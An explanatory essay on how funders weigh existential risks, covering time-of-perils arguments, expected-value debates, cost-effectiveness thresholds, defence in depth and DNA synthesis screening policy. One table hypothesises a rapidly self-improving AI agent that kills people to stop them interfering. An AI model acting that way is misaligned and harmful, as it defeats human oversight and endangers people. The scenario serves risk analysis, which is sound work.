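One reason to expect the risk to fall is that humanity may become wiser. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity had become powerful without becoming wise, and Ord hopes it will mature as a person does, acquiring patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains how this would reduce the risk so far or so soon. Some countries already contain 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would make a government's stake in survival at most about twenty times larger, which he considers far too little. But a twentyfold increase in motive might reduce the risk by more than a factor of twenty.

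Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a rational society moves workers and research into safety. In his economic model, existential risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he points out that consumption drives the risk in the model, whereas the dangers that worry most pessimists come from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could push one towards it. The model also assumes that society allocates its resources optimally, which is doubtful for a global public good.

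Others expect settling space to keep humanity safe. A colony on Mars would protect humanity against an asteroid, but Ord estimates the combined risk from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 this century, a tiny part of his total for existential risk. A hostile AI or an engineered virus that had killed everyone on Earth might well reach Mars too.

*High risk, low reward* sets aside, in a footnote, the argument that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single controller able to manage the other risks. The omission is large because AI accounts for most of Ord's estimate of total risk. If AI is mainly a transition risk, we have a straightforward reason to expect total risk to fall once the transition is over. But some later technology could bring another transition just as dangerous.

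None of these arguments shows that risk will fall to one in ten million per century, but even a small chance that it will may be enough to make reducing risk now very valuable. Suppose we think there is a 99% chance that risk stays at 20% per century forever, and a 1% chance that it drops to one in ten million after this century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would gain about 200,000*v* if the drop happens, and so about 2,000*v* in expectation. Thorstad's models show that the astronomical figures depend almost entirely on the possibility of a very safe future. To reject those figures, one has to be nearly certain that no such future is coming, or refuse to base the decision on small chances of enormous gains.

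### Surviving or flourishing

Maxipok ignores differences between "OK outcomes". *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that those differences may matter more than survival. It treats the value of the long-term future as the product of two numbers, S and F. S is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century. F is how good the future will be on average if humanity avoids one, as a share of the best that could realistically happen.

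Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, so their product is 0.08. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.001 to the product, while raising F by one point adds 0.008, eight times as much. The difference is larger if we instead reduce each one's shortfall from 100% by the same proportion. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 1%, from 20% to 19.8%, adds 0.0002 to the product. Cutting the shortfall in F by 1%, from 90% to 89.1%, adds 0.0072, 36 times as much. This second ratio ranges from 1.9 to 9,801 across the values of S and F that Forethought considers reasonable.

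Another argument is that a world someone has just saved from catastrophe was probably badly run. In one example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. Anyone who learns that their work prevented a catastrophe should be 95% confident that they live in the badly run world. The future they saved has an expected F of 1.9% instead of 10%, so the rescue is worth about a fifth of what it seemed.

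This is a good reason not to assume that only survival matters, but it is a weak guide to spending. Nobody can measure F. Forethought sets 100% at a future better than 99.99% of those one thinks possible, and a lower standard would make F higher and the ratio smaller. Raising F by a percentage point may also be much harder than raising S by the same amount. A single foundation can stockpile masks or fund AI safety research, but fair rules for governing space or for the rights of AI systems would probably need many governments to agree. Forethought accepts that if its argument fails, this difficulty is probably the reason.

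### Tiny chances and possible people

Most of these calculations multiply a small probability by a huge number. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many, yet whoever takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die for nothing. Many people think it must at least be permissible to save the thousand. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the opposite view, that one must take the gamble.

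Avoiding fanaticism also has drawbacks. A series of gambles might start with a certain modest benefit, with each later gamble offering a slightly lower chance of a far larger prize. Anyone who prefers the certain benefit to the tiny chance at the end must at some point turn down a gamble that is only slightly less likely to win than the one before, however much larger its prize. Greaves and MacAskill report work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showing that avoiding fanaticism in this way leads to extreme caution in other cases, but do not regard the question as settled.

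They also reply that the chances are not so tiny. A 35-mile bicycle ride carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet. On their estimates, $1 billion spent on AI safety has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. A donor who gives $10,000 changes the odds by about one in ten billion, so the reply works better for governments than for individuals. It also addresses only the chance of preventing a catastrophe, while the figure of 10²⁴ lives depends on a second small chance, that people will spread through space. For someone who ignores that possibility, only the first column of the table applies.

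Another objection is that nobody is harmed by never being born. On a person-affecting view, people have reason to make lives go well but no reason to create more good lives. Extinction is then terrible for those it kills, but the absence of later generations is not a further loss.

Greaves and MacAskill answer that some catastrophes leave a large population behind. If a tyrant used AI to rule forever, billions of people would live either way, and preventing the tyranny would make their lives better. The strictest person-affecting views reject even this, because a different history would produce different individuals, so no particular person would be better off. That conclusion seems hard to accept. Most of the damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are, yet few would say that the policy therefore does them no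 good. But the reply applies only to disasters that people survive, so it gives no extra reason to prevent an asteroid from killing everyone.

One can also accept that future people count but give them less weight the later they live. At a discount of 1% a year, an endless future in which every year is as good as this one is worth only about a hundred times as much as this year. Greaves and MacAskill admit that even a modest discount would defeat their argument. Most moral philosophers reject such discounting, but economists are more divided. In one survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% of specialists agreed with setting the rate at zero.

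### Counting only people alive now

All of these objections concern people who do not yet exist. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue that governments have good reason to spend far more on prevention even without counting these people. They use cost-benefit analysis, which governments already apply to road safety and pollution. It relies on the value of a statistical life, the amount a government will spend to prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American policymakers use about that figure, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025).

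Shulman and Thornley use Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply about a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They assume that each would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people. On these assumptions, an American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The superforecasters' much lower figures for AI would make this estimate considerably lower.

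Even small reductions in risk are worth large sums. Suppose a programme lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 340 million people in the United States by 0.1 percentage points. It would prevent 340,000 expected deaths, worth $3.4 trillion if each life is valued at $10 million. Each $1 million increase in the value of a life adds $340 billion. This estimate excludes people in other countries and future generations.

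It also avoids a problem that Shulman and Thornley see in the longtermist argument, which is that it would justify more spending than any electorate would accept. In Bostrom's smaller calculation, a one-in-100-million cut in risk was worth a hundred million lives. At $10 million a life, that would justify spending $1,000 trillion, more than thirty times the annual output of the United States.

Cost-benefit analysis has the opposite weakness, because it misses Parfit's point. If only present people count, a war that kills everyone is about 1% worse than a war that kills 99%. A refuge where a few thousand survivors could rebuild civilisation would fail a cost-benefit test, because it would save hardly anyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley propose that governments fund such projects only as far as present citizens are willing to pay for them out of concern for their descendants. They argue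 that this would reduce existential risk almost as much as a policy built on strong longtermism.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies the same method to AI alone. He notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect spent 4% of GDP, through lost economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that comes to about 5% of GDP a year. People could not pay such sums as readily as they pay for airbags, so Jones also builds a formal model. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified, even with no weight on future generations. That is more than $310 billion a year for the United States, according to Stanford GSB (2026), and in some scenarios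 the justified spending is above 20% of GDP.

These figures depend on how much risk the money removes. Spending 5% of GDP for twenty years roughly breaks even if it eliminates a 1% risk. If it removed only a tenth of that risk, it would cost about ten times what it was worth.

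## How do funders choose between one risk and another?

A donor with $10 million to spend on existential risk could fund AI safety research, disease surveillance or talks between nuclear powers. The donor wants to know where the next dollar would do the most good, but nobody can observe that directly. One common approach is to compare the problems by how serious they are, how easy they are to make progress on and how much money they already receive. Another is to estimate what each option would cost per unit of risk reduced and look for the cheapest.

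### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Holden Karnofsky developed the first approach around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and since late 2025 has called itself Coefficient Giving. EA Forum's *ITN framework* credits the version with a formula to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who defined the three factors as ratios in late 2014:

- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
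- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying them together cancels both percentages and leaves good done per extra dollar.

If one problem receives $100 million and an equally grave one receives $10 billion, and each doubling of funding solves 10% of either, an extra $1 million does about 100 times as much good when spent on the first. If funding for the first problem rose to $1 billion, an extra $1 million would do only about 10 times as much good there.

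| Field | Increase from an extra $1 million | Share of the problem it solves |
|---|---|---|
| Small field at $100 million | 1% | 0.144% |
| Small field at $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.0144% |
| Large field at $10 billion | 0.01% | 0.00144% |

The small field's advantage has shrunk from 100 times to 10 times, and it disappears once both fields have $10 billion. Still, the tenfold increase in funding, or 3.3 doublings, solved about 33% of the small field's problem, whereas the same $900 million would have solved about 1.2% of the large field's.

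A graver problem should get more money until its lower returns per dollar offset its greater importance. If the problems are equally tractable, that happens when spending is proportional to importance. Ord's book gives this as the rule for an ideal global portfolio, according to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, an anonymous set of reading notes. The table uses the rule to divide $1 billion among three risks, first with Ord's probabilities and then with the superforecasters' median forecasts of extinction.

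| Risk | Ord's probabilities | Superforecasters' probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $744 million | $819 million |
| Engineered pandemics | $248 million | $22 million |
| Nuclear war | $7 million | $159 million |

AI gets most of the money under both sets of estimates, but nuclear war gets more than twenty times as much under the superforecasters' estimates as under Ord's. The rule applies to all funders' combined spending. A single donor, whose money hardly changes the totals, does best by giving to whichever risk is furthest below its share under the rule.

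### Are the returns really logarithmic?

The formula is an identity, so it holds however quickly returns diminish. The example also assumed that each doubling of funding solves the same share of a problem, which means that returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt argues that this is a good first approximation for a field made up of many dissimilar problems, such as an area of research, because people tend to take the cheapest and best opportunities first. If he is right, a field whose budget grows by a steady percentage should make progress at a steady pace. New drug approvals in the United States have followed a roughly straight line over time while the resources behind them grew exponentially, although the lack of remaining easy discoveries may not fully explain this.

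Funders can use the same assumption to measure tractability. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and the research adds six months to healthy life expectancy every decade. Each 3% increase therefore adds 0.6 months, and doubling spending would add about 14 months. Someone funding AI safety has no such record and must guess what doubling spending would achieve.

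Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than this in very new fields and lower in nearly finished ones. He cites a study of leading contributors to scientific fields, which found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern in young ones. If both fields in the example followed the same square-root curve, an extra dollar would achieve 10 times as much in the small field as in the large one, rather than 100 times as much.

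Some problems also need a large sum before anything happens. When Covid-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine against it, but going from $1 million to $2 million would hardly have improved the chance of vaccinating the world, whereas going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. Early money can still be worthwhile if it attracts the rest. Logarithmic returns are a reasonable default for a funder who knows little about a problem, but one who knows more should use that knowledge.

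Another objection is that a problem may attract little money because money can do little about it. In principle, the formula covers this under tractability. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggested that doubling resources might solve 10–100% of an easy problem and 1% of a hard one. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that few problems fall outside a 100-fold range of tractability if returns are logarithmic, whereas one problem can easily be 300 times larger than another. If so, a large and neglected problem usually deserves attention even if it looks difficult.

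Extra work on an important, neglected problem may still achieve little. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* gives the example of how best to allocate the resources of outer space. Many galaxies could be at stake and hardly anyone works on the problem, but doubling that tiny effort may solve almost nothing because people can do so little about it yet. The paper suggests scoring only the part of the problem that people can reach now and lowering its importance accordingly.

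The factors also overlap. A neglected field is often tractable because nobody has taken the easy opportunities, so a donor who scores each factor by impression may count the same advantage twice. Anyone who can fill in all three ratios could also have estimated directly what an extra dollar achieves. The usual reply is that the ratios are sometimes easier to estimate. A donor may know roughly how grave a danger is and what the world spends on it without knowing what a particular grant would do. A newer version by William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder, described on the EA Forum, replaces neglectedness with "leverage", the effect of existing work on the value of further work. This version allows for constant or rising returns, but somebody still has to judge what kind of returns a field has.

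### The price of a basis point

Some estimates skip the three factors and give the cost of reducing the risk, usually in dollars per basis point (0.01 percentage points). The asteroid deflection system that Greaves and colleagues discuss would cost $20 billion and halve a one-in-a-million risk. That is a reduction of 0.005 basis points, so the system would cost $4 trillion per basis point.

Whether that is too much depends on what else the money could buy. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, reviews ten ways of deciding what a funder should be willing to pay. (He wrote the review a few years before publishing it, for the charity evaluator SoGive, so its funding figures are old.)

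He thinks three of the ten are impractical. Nobody can run a randomised trial on extinction, because that would require many copies of the world. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit for a joint achievement, would require even more copies, to show what happens without each contributor. Natural experiments, such as comparing people who barely won a fellowship with people who barely missed one, are conceivable, but most projects offer too few cases.

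He has reservations about five of the other seven. Scoring charities on a checklist is easy, for example, but a score twice as high does not mean twice the value. Following another funder's choices means taking on that funder's constraints, and if all funders defer to one another, a good project may go unfunded because each takes the others' silence as a bad sign. The only two methods he recommends without reservation are estimating intermediate results, such as good research papers or contact with policymakers, and setting thresholds that make a decision obvious.

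He sets his strictest threshold by imagining that everyone working on existential risk spends all the available money and eliminates the risk. Spending $10 billion to eliminate a 20% risk, or 2,000 basis points, would cost $5 million per basis point. His own ranges, $3–15 billion and 7–30%, give a mean of $5.4 million, and he thinks funders should eagerly buy risk reduction at that price. He sets his loosest threshold by imagining a project that employs 10–100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduces the risk from 100% to zero. The median cost is about $3 billion per basis point, and he would reject anything more expensive.

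He also estimates how much AI safety research has cost per basis point of existential risk reduced, assuming that between 300 and 10,000 people have together cut the risk by 0.01–2%. The median is $27 million. The mean is $94 billion, about 3,500 times higher, because under some combinations of guesses the work achieved almost nothing for its cost. SoGive suspected that the field was smaller than he assumed and had achieved more. He accepts that the field may instead have done harm, because the rationalist community, the source of many of its ideas, was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

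| Price per basis point | Source of the figure |
|---|---|
| $5.4 million | NunoSempere's strictest threshold |
| $27 million | Past AI safety research, median estimate |
| $100 million to $1 billion | A forum contributor's gut feeling about which grants are worth making |
| $3 billion | NunoSempere's loosest threshold |
| $20 billion | Open Philanthropy's valuation, apparently for comparison with global development |
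| $4 trillion | The asteroid deflection system |

The asteroid system costs over a thousand times as much as the loosest threshold allows, yet at Greaves and colleagues' figure of $400 per life, it is ten times as cost-effective as mosquito nets. Both results can be right, because deflecting asteroids may be better than buying nets even if a donor could probably reduce existential risk far more by spending the money elsewhere. NunoSempere thinks people have confused these two comparisons and so overvalued existential risk projects. He values good headphones at $6,000 or more, but would not pay that when he can buy an excellent pair for under $500.

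It is easy to make conversion errors with such small units. His review converts one model's default setting, a 0.6% reduction for $8–20 billion, into $1.6–4 million per basis point, which would meet his strictest threshold. The correct figure is $133–333 million, which is too high to meet it.

### Several catastrophes at once

So far each risk has had its own calculation. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, prove that this can give the wrong answer when prevention is expensive enough to affect the whole economy.

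In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to strike at a known future date unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. Welfare in each period is −1/*C*, where *C* is consumption, so a further loss hurts more when people are already poor. Adding welfare across the two periods gives a negative total for every option, and the best option is the one with the total closest to zero.

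| Policy | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Suppose society faces two identical catastrophes, and preventing each would cost 35% of its consumption. It should prevent one and accept the other. Society should be willing to give up as much as 40% of its consumption to prevent the first, but paying for that leaves it poorer, and preventing the second is then worth only 33% of what it has left.

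For any number of catastrophes, the best set to prevent is the one that maximises

(1 + *B*₁ + *B*₂ + …) / [(1 + *K*₁)(1 + *K*₂)…],

where *B* is the benefit of preventing a catastrophe and *K* is the cost, both measured in utility. The benefits add, but the costs multiply. Suppose the first catastrophe has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and two others each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. Preventing only the first scores 2/1.5, or 1.33, which is the best result for any single one. Preventing all three scores 1.37. Preventing the second and third and leaving the first scores 1.41, the highest of all. Someone who started with the best single project and kept adding to it would never find that combination.

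Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven hazards, using numbers they call very rough. With moderate aversion to loss, society should prevent a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With stronger aversion, it should prevent the climate catastrophe, which is unlikely but severe, and no longer prevent bioterrorism or storms. On their figures, preventing each of the seven would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

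A foundation can mostly ignore this problem, because its grants are too small to change how rich society is. A government that followed Jones's advice and spent several per cent of GDP on AI risk could not ignore it. Even then, the usual rule of preventing whatever is worth more than it costs to prevent still holds if utility rises with the logarithm of consumption. Martin and Pindyck think that assumption understates how averse people are to loss. The larger limitation is that the catastrophes they model leave people alive but poorer. A second danger then makes it more valuable to prevent the first, since poorer people feel each loss more. With extinction, a second danger makes it less valuable. In Thorstad's model, a high risk in later centuries shortens the future that preventing extinction now would protect.

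### Comparing existential risk with other causes

A donor may also be choosing between existential risk and another cause, such as malaria or the treatment of farm animals. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built models that compare all three, and *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024) describes the results.

One model, by Laura Duffy, counts only the next 120 to 180 years and assumes that the population and its quality of life stay about the same. It allows for projects that backfire. In one scenario, a project has a 20% chance of having any effect, and any effect has a 55% chance of being good, so the project has an 11% chance of helping and a 9% chance of doing harm. If $1 billion removes 10 basis points of risk when the project helps and adds 5 when it does harm, the expected reduction is 0.65 basis points, compared with 10 if the project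 were certain to help.

Surveys of researchers suggest that an effective project removes between 0.1 and 10 basis points of existential risk per $1 billion. Duffy found that projects removing less than about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion are about as cost-effective as malaria nets. Projects that remove much more are 10 to 50 times as cost-effective as nets, or about 100 times under the most favourable assumptions. If one accepts Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much chickens can suffer, campaigns to free hens from cages did at least as well as existential risk work in every plausible scenario. Clatterbuck acknowledges that many people will find those estimates too high.

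The other model, by Arvo Muñoz Morán, has no time limit, and its results vary enormously. If humanity is in a time of perils and the value of each period grows with the cube of time, the future is worth 110 million times as much as it would be if both risk and value stayed constant. As in Thorstad's models, even a small chance of the most optimistic combination accounts for most of the average.

Giving up strict expected value still leaves the choice open, because people can be averse to different kinds of risk. A funder who most wants to avoid the worst outcomes has extra reason to guard against extinction, while one who most wants to avoid spending money for nothing has extra reason to buy bed nets. Clatterbuck reports that Rethink Priorities' risk-averse models sometimes favoured existential risk work more strongly than expected value did, and sometimes favoured global health.

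### Dividing the money under doubt

Instead of looking for a single ranking, a funder facing this much disagreement can divide its budget among the moral outlooks it finds plausible and spend each share according to that outlook. Open Philanthropy called its version of this approach worldview diversification. Suppose a funder with $100 million thinks it equally likely that only present people matter and that all future people matter just as much. Maximizing expected value across both outlooks would probably send everything to existential risk, because reducing that risk has such enormous value under the second. Under worldview diversification, the funder might allocate $50 million to each outlook.

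The best argument for splitting money between the two outlooks is that they have no agreed common unit, so funders should not automatically favour the one with larger numbers. Diminishing returns are another reason to split it. But no theory determines what the shares should be, and a funder can always defend an existing budget by calling it diversified. The outlooks may also agree more than their labels suggest. On Duffy's figures, someone who counted only the next few generations would still fund the most effective existential risk projects ahead of malaria nets.

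As Coefficient Giving, the organisation now has one fund for AI and another for biosecurity and pandemics. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes a further fund for research, training and career changes that cut across the two. There, Coefficient Giving appeals to importance and neglectedness, arguing that advanced AI and bioengineering could do severe or irreversible harm and that few people and relatively little money go into preventing it. The description gives no probabilities and no price per basis point of risk, so an outsider cannot tell from it how much risk a grant would have to remove to qualify.

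The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines the opinions of several people, whom it calls recommenders. Each reads the applications and states how valuable the first dollars to each organisation would be, and how quickly that value falls as the organisation gets more money. A computer program then calculates how each recommender would divide a budget. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their figures, and the funders decide how much weight to give each recommender.

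Suppose two recommenders each have $1 million to allocate. One thinks the first $600,000 to a biosecurity group is the best use of money available and would give the rest to an AI group. The other would give the AI group everything. The biosecurity group gets $600,000 and the AI group gets $1.4 million. If both recommenders had needed to agree, the biosecurity group would have got nothing, so the process favours projects that one person is enthusiastic about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. Nobody has to say how dangerous AI is compared with pandemics, because the split comes from judgements about particular organisations. Pooling opinions can correct one person's mistake, but it doesn't help if all the recommenders overrate the same danger.

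## At what stage, and by what steps, can the risk be lowered?

A funder that has chosen a risk still has to decide at what stage to act. Money for reducing pandemic risk could go toward keeping dangerous DNA away from people who would misuse it, detecting an outbreak early, or equipping a refuge where a few people could survive one. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) sorts such options by the stage at which they would stop the disaster.

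### Three layers of defence

A catastrophe can cause extinction only if it starts, grows to a global scale, and then either reaches everyone or leaves the survivors unable to recover. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start, and response keeps one that has started from becoming global. Resilience is humanity's ability to survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. Humanity is resilient partly because people live all over the planet, including in some places with years of stored food.

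The risk of extinction is the product of three probabilities:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that a catastrophe starts, *g* is the chance that it goes global if it starts, and *e* is the chance that it ends in extinction if it goes global. Suppose these are 10%, 20% and 5%. The risk of extinction is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Halving any of the three probabilities halves the total risk. Subtracting one percentage point from a probability lowers the total more when that probability is smaller. The total falls by 10% if the point comes off *c*, by 5% if it comes off *g* and by 20% if it comes off *e*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to ask which probability they can halve the most times.

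For some hazards, spending on one of the layers is nearly useless. A large asteroid does its damage everywhere at once, so *g*, the chance that the disaster becomes global, is close to 100% and very hard to lower. The money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food instead. Where every layer has a decent chance of working, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend strengthening all three, because the cheap opportunities in any one layer run out.

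They add that this holds only for a fairly large budget. Suppose, for example, that the first halving of *e* costs $1 billion and each further halving costs twice as much, while halving *c* costs $20 billion. The first five halvings of *e* together cost $31 billion, and the sixth would cost $32 billion. A funder with less than $31 billion should put everything into resilience, and only a richer one has reason to pay for prevention. The advice to spread money across the layers therefore suits governments, or all funders taken together, better than a single foundation.

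The layers can also fail together. Suppose that half the time countries cooperate well, and the three probabilities are 5%, 10% and 2%. The other half of the time they barely cooperate, and the probabilities are 15%, 30% and 8%. The averages are still 10%, 20% and 5%, but the risk of extinction is 0.185%, nearly twice as high as before, because most catastrophes start when cooperation is poor, which is also when response and resilience are weakest. The formula still works if *g* and *e* describe the world as it would be after a catastrophe had begun, but people can easily estimate them for an ordinary year instead.

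Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge leaving out such interactions. Travel restrictions during a pandemic, for instance, could slow both the spread of the disease and research on a treatment. They describe a smaller case of one disaster disabling the defences against another. The deadliest accident in aviation history was a collision between two planes on a runway. A terrorist attack elsewhere had diverted so many flights to that airport that planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

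A more basic objection is that outcomes milder than extinction also matter. The table shows how each halving affects them in the original example.

| Probability halved | Chance of a catastrophe | Chance of a global catastrophe | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |
| *c* (it starts) | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| *g* (it goes global) | 10% | 1% | 0.05% |
| *e* (it causes extinction) | 10% | 2% | 0.05% |

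Prevention improves all three columns, while resilience improves only the last. Anyone who also cares about the deaths of a few hundred million people should therefore favour prevention, and to a lesser degree response, more than the extinction figures alone suggest. *Extinction of the human species* argues that even someone concerned only with extinction has reason to agree, because a civilisation that handles lesser disasters well would have more resources and better foresight when a worse one came.

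A layer of defence can fail in different ways against different hazards, and even against two versions of the same hazard. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify several scenarios by how the layers might fail.

| Scenario | How it starts | How it grows | How it ends humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | A small group intends harm | Each infected person infects others | People carry it everywhere they live |
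| A false alarm sets off a nuclear war | A system or a person makes a mistake | A few people control enormous force | A nuclear winter stops food growing |
| A conventional war turns nuclear | States fight on purpose | A few people control enormous force | Civilisation never recovers, and a later disaster finishes it |
| An AI system improves itself unexpectedly fast | Its makers do not foresee the danger | One advance produces a very powerful agent | The agent kills people to stop them interfering |

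### From a grant to a lower risk

Once funders know where a disaster could be stopped, they still have to judge whether a particular grant would help to stop it. Many ask for a theory of change, the chain of steps by which an activity is meant to bring about its goal. Writing the steps out is useful because all of them have to work. If there are five steps, and each has an 80% chance of working when the earlier ones have worked, the whole chain has only about a 33% chance of working.

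It also shows where extra effort would help most. Suppose four steps have a 90% chance of working and one has a 20% chance, so the chain works 13% of the time. Raising a strong step from 90% to 100% brings the total to under 15%, while raising the weak one from 20% to 30% brings it to nearly 20%.

Most work on existential risk follows one of four chains.

| Kind of work | Chain from grant to lower risk | Link most likely to break |
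|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Grant → researchers' time → a method that works → developers adopt it → fewer accidents or attacks | Adoption: the method may cost developers time or money |
| Field-building | Grant → courses, fellowships or new posts → more people in the field → useful work that nobody would otherwise have done → lower risk | Useful extra work: some recruits would have joined anyway, and others achieve little |
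| Policy and law | Grant → a proposal → a government adopts it → an agency enforces it → companies comply → lower risk | Enforcement: a rule may lack money, inspectors or authority over the worst offenders |
| Stockpiles and other material preparation | Grant → purchase → years of upkeep → delivery in an emergency → people use the supplies → fewer deaths | Delivery: supplies in a warehouse protect nobody |

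The weakest link varies from case to case, and identifying it is a matter of judgement. The effect of field-building is the hardest of the four to trace, because the people it recruits then have to do research, policy work or something else with a chain of its own.

In *Transcript*, a talk about the early-warning project SecureBio Detection, Kaufman (2026) describes a case where publishing a list of wanted projects seems to have worked. Two biosecurity specialists listed projects they wanted somebody to start, with an early-detection centre at the top. Kaufman read the list, thought somebody ought to set up the centre, and later joined the project he now leads. He warns that his account is too neat, and that key decisions followed from mistakes, personality conflicts and luck. We also can't tell from it how many other people read the list and did nothing.

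### Engineered pandemics

The best-developed theory of change in biosecurity concerns synthetic DNA. Researchers order it from commercial suppliers for ordinary work, and someone trying to build a dangerous virus would usually need it too. Suppliers can check the sequence and the customer before shipping. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy from the Institute for Progress, compares this with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, such as sales of laboratory equipment. It ranks DNA higher partly because a DNA order reveals far more about the buyer's intentions than an order for pipettes. The market is also small. About 200 companies make gene-length DNA, and some 70% of them are in the United States, China or the European Union.

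The plan is for funders to pay for policy research and cheap screening tools, governments to make screening compulsory, most suppliers to screen as a result, and would-be attackers to give up or get caught. IFP wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate customers should still be able to buy DNA cheaply, and an attacker should not be able to tell which suppliers screen.

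Sources disagree about whether 80% would be enough. Writing as a supplier in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack argues that one company's failure can undermine all the others. IFP replies with the example of LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which cars did.

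IFP and a biosecurity expert also modelled an attacker's choices. In the model, raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% achieved almost nothing, but the benefit rose quickly once coverage passed 50–60%. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a dangerous order, an order sent to a random supplier would have a 72% chance of being caught. If the attacker knew which suppliers to avoid, that chance would fall towards zero, so the case for partial coverage depends heavily on attackers not having that information.

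The LoJack comparison is weaker than it looks. A car thief steals repeatedly for profit and can be put off by a modest chance of arrest, while someone planning mass murder may accept a much higher chance and needs to succeed only once. The people who developed the strategy also run programmes based on it, so an independent test of the model would be useful. Still, Gammack and IFP both conclude that voluntary screening is not enough. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can take business from one that doesn't. In June 2026 a group of scientists, technologists and former officials also called for more than voluntary screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

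On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that backs the screening of synthetic DNA orders with testing and penalties. From October 2027, when it takes full effect, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Laboratory machines that make DNA must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not approved, apart from limited offline use. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

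This policy could fail to lower the risk in several ways. It does not cover buyers who take no federal money, and a later administration can change it. NIST has to write the standards and test the suppliers only if funding is available. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who welcomes the policy but notes that NIST must do a great deal in a short time without knowing whether it will get the money. Certification may also conflict with IFP's wish to keep attackers uncertain, since honest buyers need to know which suppliers qualify.

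A law could cover private buyers as well. A bill described in Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis companies to screen. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warns that Congress may deadlock, that American jurisdiction is limited, and that the industry may capture its regulator. She is more hopeful about the effect abroad, because foreign suppliers may screen to keep American customers. IFP knows of at least one German supplier that adopted a better screening tool for this reason.

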